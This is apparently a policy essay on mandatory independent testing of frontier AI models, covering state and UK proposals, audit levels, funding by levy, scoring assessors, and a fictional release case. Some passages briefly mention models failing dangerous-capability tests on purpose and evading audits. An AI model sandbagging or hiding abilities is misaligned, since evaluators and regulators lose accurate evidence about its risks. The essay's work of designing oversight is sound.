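Massachusetts may become the first American state to require independent tests of AI models. In July 2026 its Senate passed a provision that would require leading developers to undergo an independent review of catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would judge a model's dangers without relying on the developer's guidelines. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. The House bill lacks the provision, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026).

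Senate negotiators are drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry. The idea is based on FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the AI Safety Index, published a stricter model bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December. It would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys a dangerous system, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

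*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes private auditors under public licence. Companies and non-profits would do the audits, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" would accredit them, inspect their work and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. A government would approve the accrediting body's standards. The proposal is modelled on the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. AEF-1, an existing basic standard for AI evaluators, covers matters such as conflicts of interest, limits on access and restrictions on what evaluators may publish.

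The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any legal power to obtain access to models, verify safety claims independently or stop a deployment. It also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public testers and the company disagree.

### Test the model, endorse the rating or audit the process

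An assessor can test the model itself, judge whether the developer's rating is reasonable, or check that the developer followed its own procedures. The budget evidence supports independent estimates, since euro governments over the deficit limit were much less optimistic where another body made its own forecast. Illinois has chosen to audit procedures. Ryan reports that OpenAI's head of state policy compared this to a yearly car inspection and criticised the Massachusetts reviews as being like taking the engine apart. However, an audit of procedures would not show whether the developer had underestimated the model's capabilities.

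*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance, with very uncertain costs:

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can find | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation |
| 2 | Several months, $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results, differences between policy and practice | Hidden training runs, long-running concealment |
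| 3 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Even small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

Level 1 assessments take few enough resources that every advanced model could have one, but they would leave most of the elicitation gap in place. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An assessor should therefore do a level 2 assessment, with its own elicitation, of any model that might be near a threshold.

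Testing every model this thoroughly would waste scarce staff. The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes smaller roles for outside assessors, such as checking a safety conclusion with a different method or supplying expertise the developer lacks. For models far below every threshold, it would be enough to review the developer's evidence and retest a random sample. A yearly audit of procedures is still useful, because it shows whether the developer submitted every model it should have for assessment.

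An independent assessor can still use a poor test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure. The assessor therefore needs a research budget as well as testers.

### How much force a finding should have

Britain's AI Security Institute can only advise. A comply-or-explain duty would add some pressure, but the Austrian fiscal council's experience suggests that a company could explain itself late, briefly and without much press coverage. A binding finding is harder to ignore. Chile's government has to use its expert panels' figures, which seems to be an important reason the panels work.

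The objection to binding findings is that the assessor will make mistakes, and a mistaken finding could hold back a useful product for months. The assessor might also become reluctant to find that a model has crossed a threshold if it had to impose the consequences itself. The European Commission faces this conflict because it both forecasts deficits and enforces the deficit limit.

Separating the two decisions would reduce both problems. The assessor would decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and its finding would stand unless the developer disproved it before an appeal panel within a few weeks. A regulator would decide what had to happen as a result, and the basic safeguards would apply during the appeal. The Commons committee argues that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. This division is consistent with that argument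 because the assessor would measure the danger without deciding how much society should accept.

The extent of the regulator's power is a political question. Anthropic has reportedly given American lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action against models to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons (Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). This would protect companies from arbitrary bans. But requiring imminence suits capability thresholds poorly, because most are meant to trigger safeguards before anyone is about to use the model for an attack.

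### Access without inheriting the developer's view

An assessor that works mainly from the developer's documents would probably repeat the developer's mistakes, as the European Commission seems to have done with national budget forecasts. To find out how dangerous a model could be, the assessor needs a version without safeguards, permission to train it further, and enough computing power to make many attempts.

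The assessor also needs the company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and accounts of how the company used its computing power, along with staff interviews. These could reveal a higher estimate that the company did not publish, or a test it stopped early. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as they do in financial auditing.

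The developer knows things an outsider doesn't, such as which tools get the best work out of the model, and ignoring this knowledge would make the assessment less accurate. The assessor should therefore record its own estimate before reading the developer's, then examine the developer's evidence and explain any change. Readers can then judge the reason for a change, such as a drop from 72 to 71 because two test questions turned out to have been in the training data. If the estimate instead drops to 68 after a meeting with executives, readers can ask what the assessor learned there.

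The developer should not see the test questions, because it could use them to prepare its next model for the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure test environments that the developer cannot observe, and hidden markers in the questions that would later show whether a model had been trained on them.

### Who pays and who chooses

Under the Massachusetts provision, developers would hire their own evaluators, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Auditors in Gujarat reported false pollution readings under the same arrangement. They became much more accurate when a central fund paid them, researchers assigned them at random, and engineers repeated some of their measurements.

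AI assessment could copy all three changes. A 0.1% levy on a developer's revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million, enough for about 20 level 2 assessments at the low end of the estimated cost. The regulator would assign a qualified team by lot, and the developer could object only to a specific conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a single body handle accreditation and funding, because companies now either test their own models or choose the outside testers.

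*Frontier AI Auditing* also considers having insurers pay for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but it recommends no particular funding model because there is so little evidence. Insurers would be useful for risks they cover, but would have less reason to care about a catastrophe whose damages far exceeded any policy. A levy is therefore the better choice for catastrophic risks, although an unfriendly legislature could cut it, as Hungary's cut the funding of its fiscal council. Fixing the rate in law for several years would make a cut more noticeable.

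A common rule in financial auditing is that no client should supply more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. This would be hard to follow in AI, where there may be only a dozen clients. Paying assessors from a common fund makes the rule less important, because no single developer could then threaten to take its business elsewhere.

The assessor's leaders should serve a single long term, perhaps seven years, so that they have no reason to please whoever could reappoint them. After leaving, they should wait before joining a developer. There is little direct evidence for these rules, since researchers could not identify which features made fiscal councils effective, but the rules have few drawbacks.

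Strict rules on past employment could exclude most of the people who know how to test advanced models. Many of these people also own shares in AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but letting recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. This seems sensible as long as the public report discloses everyone's financial interests.

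### What to publish

The public should learn the finding, the reasons for it, how long the team had, how much computing power it used and what access the company refused. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether a model failed a thorough test or a hurried one. The full report should go to the company's board and the regulator.

The assessor should keep test questions, working attacks and ways around safeguards secret. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it does not necessarily make scores more meaningful. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI developers compete for customers. When evaluators hid the test questions and how they weighted different skills, scores matched customers' satisfaction more closely on most tests but less closely on a few. The simulation concerned ordinary products,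 and the paper presents it as a source of hypotheses, but it suggests that a second team should check whether a secret test measures the right thing.

Developers will want to review reports before publication. They should be able to correct factual errors, with their comments on the record. But their approval should not be required for publication, as OpenAI's was for METR's GPT-5 report. If the developer and the assessor disagree about whether a passage is too dangerous to publish, the regulator should decide.

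### Scoring past assessments

Assessors can also be biased. An assessor that expects blame for every missed danger, but none for an unnecessary delay, has a reason to overstate models' dangerous capabilities. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility was too optimistic about productivity for years, even though it had no budget of its own to defend. A different body should therefore retest a random sample of models some months after release and publish the errors of both the developer and the assessor.

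Probabilities make this easier. Suppose an assessor states the chance that a model is over a threshold, and later evidence settles the question. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model was over and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. An assessor that honestly believes the chance is 30% expects these scores:

| Stated chance | Score if over | Score if under | Expected score |
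|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A developer gets the best expected score by answering honestly. It should also state a probability, which would show over time whether it was overconfident near thresholds. However, later evidence may never settle some cases. Reviewers should test all the sampled models equally thoroughly, whatever their ratings.

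### Changing the rule so that honesty costs less

Even a good assessor will have trouble if developers gain a great deal from hiding capabilities. In the shading model, a developer understates a score when it lies within √(2*C*/*k*) points above the threshold, where *C* is the burden of the duties and *k* reflects the likely penalty for misreporting. The table compares different rules, starting with a threshold of 70, *C* = 8 and *k* = 1:

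| Rule | Scores the developer understates | Largest understatement |
|---|---|---|
| One duty of 8 at 70 | 70 to 74 | 4 points |
| Duty reduced to 2 | 70 to 72 | 2 points |
| Four duties of 2, at 70, 74, 78 and 82 | The first two points above each line | 2 points |
| A duty that rises by 1 with every point over 70 | Everything over 70 | 1 point |
| One duty of 8, with a safety margin that lowers the line to 66 | 66 to 70 | 4 points |
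| One duty of 8 at 70, with detection four times as likely | 70 to 72 | 2 points |

Lighter obligations reduce developers' temptation to underestimate capabilities, but they can also reduce protection. It would be better to make the same safeguards less burdensome, for example by having developers build them before a model needs them. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have found it easy to accept high ratings in biology once they had built their safeguards this way.

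Graduated duties lead to smaller errors than a single threshold does, but across more of the scale. If duties increase smoothly with capability, nearly every developer above the level where they begin understates its capabilities by the same amount, so an outsider could add that amount back. However, this requires a reliable numerical scale, which hardly any capability threshold has. Increasing duties in a few steps is more practical.

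A safety margin of four points would ensure that every model over 70 faced the duties, even if its developer understated its score. But it would be unfair to honest developers. One whose model scored 68 would take on all the duties, while a less honest competitor whose model had the same score would report 65 and avoid them. Margins are better suited to honest measurement error than to deliberate understatement.

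A more promising idea is to add a lower threshold that triggers a much smaller duty. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that staff report capabilities well before they reach the level that would trigger a pause. The proposal is for a US government project, but companies could follow the same principle. Suppose that any score of 60 or more triggers an outside test, with a burden of only 0.5. A developer whose model scores 72 would have to report less than 60 to avoid both this test and the duties at 70. The expected penalty for that lie is 12²/2, or 72, far more than the burden of 8.5 it would avoid. The developer would do better to report the score and let the outside test go ahead.

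This works only if someone checks the low scores. If *k* fell to 0.1, the expected penalty would be 7.2, and hiding the capability would be worthwhile. Random tests of models below the lower line are therefore essential.

The law should also presume that a model near the threshold has crossed it unless the evidence shows otherwise. Developers would then gain nothing by testing less. If the threshold is 50%, a model that solves 42% of 50 tasks would not overcome this presumption. The developer would need the same result on about 150 tasks. The presumption will apply to some harmless models. Extra tasks would not correct weak elicitation, so the outside team should decide which tools and how much computing to use.

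Penalties based on later evidence resemble the Italian rules that judged towns on actual results. These penalties should not apply to every low rating that turns out to be wrong, because developers might then avoid investigating their models after release. A regulator should fine a developer that hid a higher estimate, departed from the agreed test or refused to investigate. An honest error should count against the developer in its published record and lead to a more demanding test next time.

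Employees are often the only people who know about a higher estimate, so protecting them raises the chance of detection without more testing. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, a standard that is easier to meet than proving a specific danger. Staff should also have an internal channel that must resolve their concerns, with a representative who can speak for them so that they stay anonymous. Some complaints will be mistaken or malicious, but the assessor can check a claim about a test by rerunning the test.

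### What recent theory adds

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, look for rules under which developers choose to enter the market if their models meet a requirement and to stay out otherwise. Their regulator sees only how a model behaves in tests, and offers licences whose value depends on the results.

For example, suppose a regulator wants to allow only models that succeed at fewer than 10% of dangerous tasks. Entering the market costs the developer 9. The regulator draws one task at random, and the licence is worth 10 if the model fails the task and nothing if it succeeds. A developer whose model has a 5% success rate expects a licence worth 9.5, so it enters, while one whose model has a 20% success rate expects only 8 and stays out. A real scheme would use many tasks, because the result of a single task is mostly luck.

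Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can work only if every random mixture of forbidden models is also forbidden. This is a problem for checklists. Suppose a model must stay under 10% in both cyberattacks and biology:

| | Cyberattacks | Biology | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16% | 2% | No |
| Model B | 2% | 16% | No |
| A service that sends half of all requests to each | 9% | 9% | Yes |

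The developer could pass the checklist by mixing two models that each fail it. The regulator could close this loophole by requiring the two rates to add up to less than 10%, but that would also exclude a model that scores 6% on both, which met the original rule. An assessor with access to the developer's systems could more simply test each model separately.

The theory also assumes that test results reflect what the model can do. This assumption is hard to rely on for dangerous capabilities, because the developer benefits when the model fails, and a model can fail on purpose or because it lacks good tools. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* studies how to give AI systems that can hide their abilities an incentive to be honest. Applied to developers, this means that a developer whose model scores 72 must do at least as well by reporting 72 as by reporting 69. The regulator can punish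 concealment or reward openness, for example with a faster decision. The paper also studies scoring agents against their peers, which here could mean having two teams test the same model without communicating.

### Expertise, delay and leaks

Few people can test advanced AI for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the main organisations testing advanced AI for safety employed only a few hundred specialists at the start of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, while Apollo Research had 15 to 20 people. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the UK AI assurance market, but testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons requires rarer skills than checking a recruitment tool.

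The shortage of specialists limits what an assessor can do but does not rule one out. If each assessment took eight people three months, 30 a year would require the equivalent of 60 full-time specialists. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, argues that existing government systems cannot detect the risks or judge the safeguards (paper featured in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) offers a partial counterexample in the British institute, which has recruited well despite paying less than companies do. Public bodies could also train academics for part-time work. The think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to support new assessors through grants and competitions.

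OpenAI objects that the Massachusetts reviews would slow the release of models that help defend against cyberattacks. Such delays would be harmful, especially when attackers already have similar tools, but a fixed deadline would limit them. The assessor could prepare its tests while the model is still training. If the assessor missed the deadline, the developer could release the model with the safeguards for the higher level. Trusted defenders could get access earlier. Events such as a new release or a serious incident should also trigger reviews, because a review every 120 days could come too early for one model and too late for another.

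Outside access creates a risk of leaks, and a stolen model without safeguards could do more harm than a rating that is too low. The model should therefore stay on the developer's computers, with assessors working on site or through monitored machines. Different people could examine different parts so that nobody learns everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions that Anthropic and the British institute have tried technology that hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer, but only on small systems. For now, the assessor has to rely on ordinary security and penalties for staff who reveal secrets.

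### Capture, legal shields and developers abroad

An industry can gain influence over its regulator by supplying staff, money or ideas. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. Steele's argument is a good reason to be wary of a FINRA for AI if developers dominate its board. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that the success of such a body will depend on its design.

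Public bodies can also become too close to the companies they regulate. Most of the assessor's board should therefore come from outside both AI development and auditing, and more than one government could appoint its members. Private teams may do much of the testing, but a public body should choose them, repeat some of their work and issue the finding.

A developer might use a favourable assessment as a defence after its model causes harm. Some proposals would give companies legal protection in return for accepting audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that broad protection in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. A court should be able to consider the assessment as evidence, but the assessment should not end the case, because the developer may have known something that the assessor did not. Assessors also need some legal protection, because a small team might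 refuse to test the riskiest models if it feared that the developer would sue over an honest finding.

Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing in December 2026. He warned that acting alone could cut the country off from technology developed abroad, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). This is a serious objection for a medium-sized market, because a company that would accept an outside test to keep its customers in the EU or the United States might not accept one to sell in Britain.

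The rules should apply to any company that sells in a market, wherever it develops its models, as the EU's do. Countries could also accept each other's assessments, so that a developer needed only one thorough test for several markets. This would also address part of OpenAI's complaint about inconsistent state laws. Rules based on sales would do little about a foreign model that anyone can download, because its developer may have no local business to regulate. Government testers could still examine such a model and warn the public about it.

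### One release from forecast to review

Suppose a fictional company, Northlight, is training a model called Heron. The law requires outside tests once a model reaches 60 on a scale of cyberattack ability, safeguards at 70, and stricter safeguards at 80.

| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks before training ends | Northlight files a forecast | 64, with a 20% chance of 70 or more |
| 2 weeks after training | Northlight reports its own test | 66 |
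| 5 weeks after | The outside team records its own estimate | 72 (interval 67 to 77) |
| 6 weeks after | The assessor publishes its finding | 71 (interval 66 to 76) |
| 8 weeks after | Northlight releases Heron with safeguards | Identity checks, monitoring |
| 6 months after release | A different team retests Heron | 73 with the original tools, 79 with current ones |

Because the forecast of 64 is above the lower line, the assessor picks a team at random before training ends and pays it from the levy. The team files its plan with the assessor in advance, including the tasks, the computing budget and the decision rule. Under this rule, Heron counts as over the threshold unless the upper end of the confidence interval is below 70.

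When training ends, Northlight gives the team a version of Heron that does not refuse requests. The team works on Northlight's computers, but the company cannot see the test questions. Once the team has recorded its score of 72, it opens Northlight's results to find out why they are 6 points lower. Northlight had allowed Heron 10 million tokens per task, while the team allowed 50 million. When the team repeats its test with the lower limit, Heron scores 68, so the difference in token limits accounts for 4 of the 6 points.

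Northlight then shows that two of the team's tasks resemble exercises in Heron's training data. The team removes those tasks, and its estimate falls from 72 to 71. The assessor puts the chance that Heron is over the threshold at 65% and finds that the company has not overcome the presumption. Northlight could appeal, but it already has the safeguards from an earlier model and decides to release Heron with them. The public report explains the change in the estimate but leaves out the tasks.

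Six months after the release, the assessor's reviewers draw Heron in their random sample. The retest with the original tools gives 73, so Northlight's test result was 7 points too low and the assessor's finding 2 points too low. The reviewers treat the retest as confirmation that Heron was over the threshold. Northlight's forecast of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64, and the assessor's 65% gets 0.12.

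The regulator checks Northlight's records for signs of shading and finds that the company chose its token budget before testing began and reported its highest estimate. The regulator therefore imposes no fine but requires Northlight to allow at least 50 million tokens per task for its next model. Meanwhile, better tools have raised Heron's score to 79, one point below the threshold for stricter safeguards, so the assessor orders a new test immediately.
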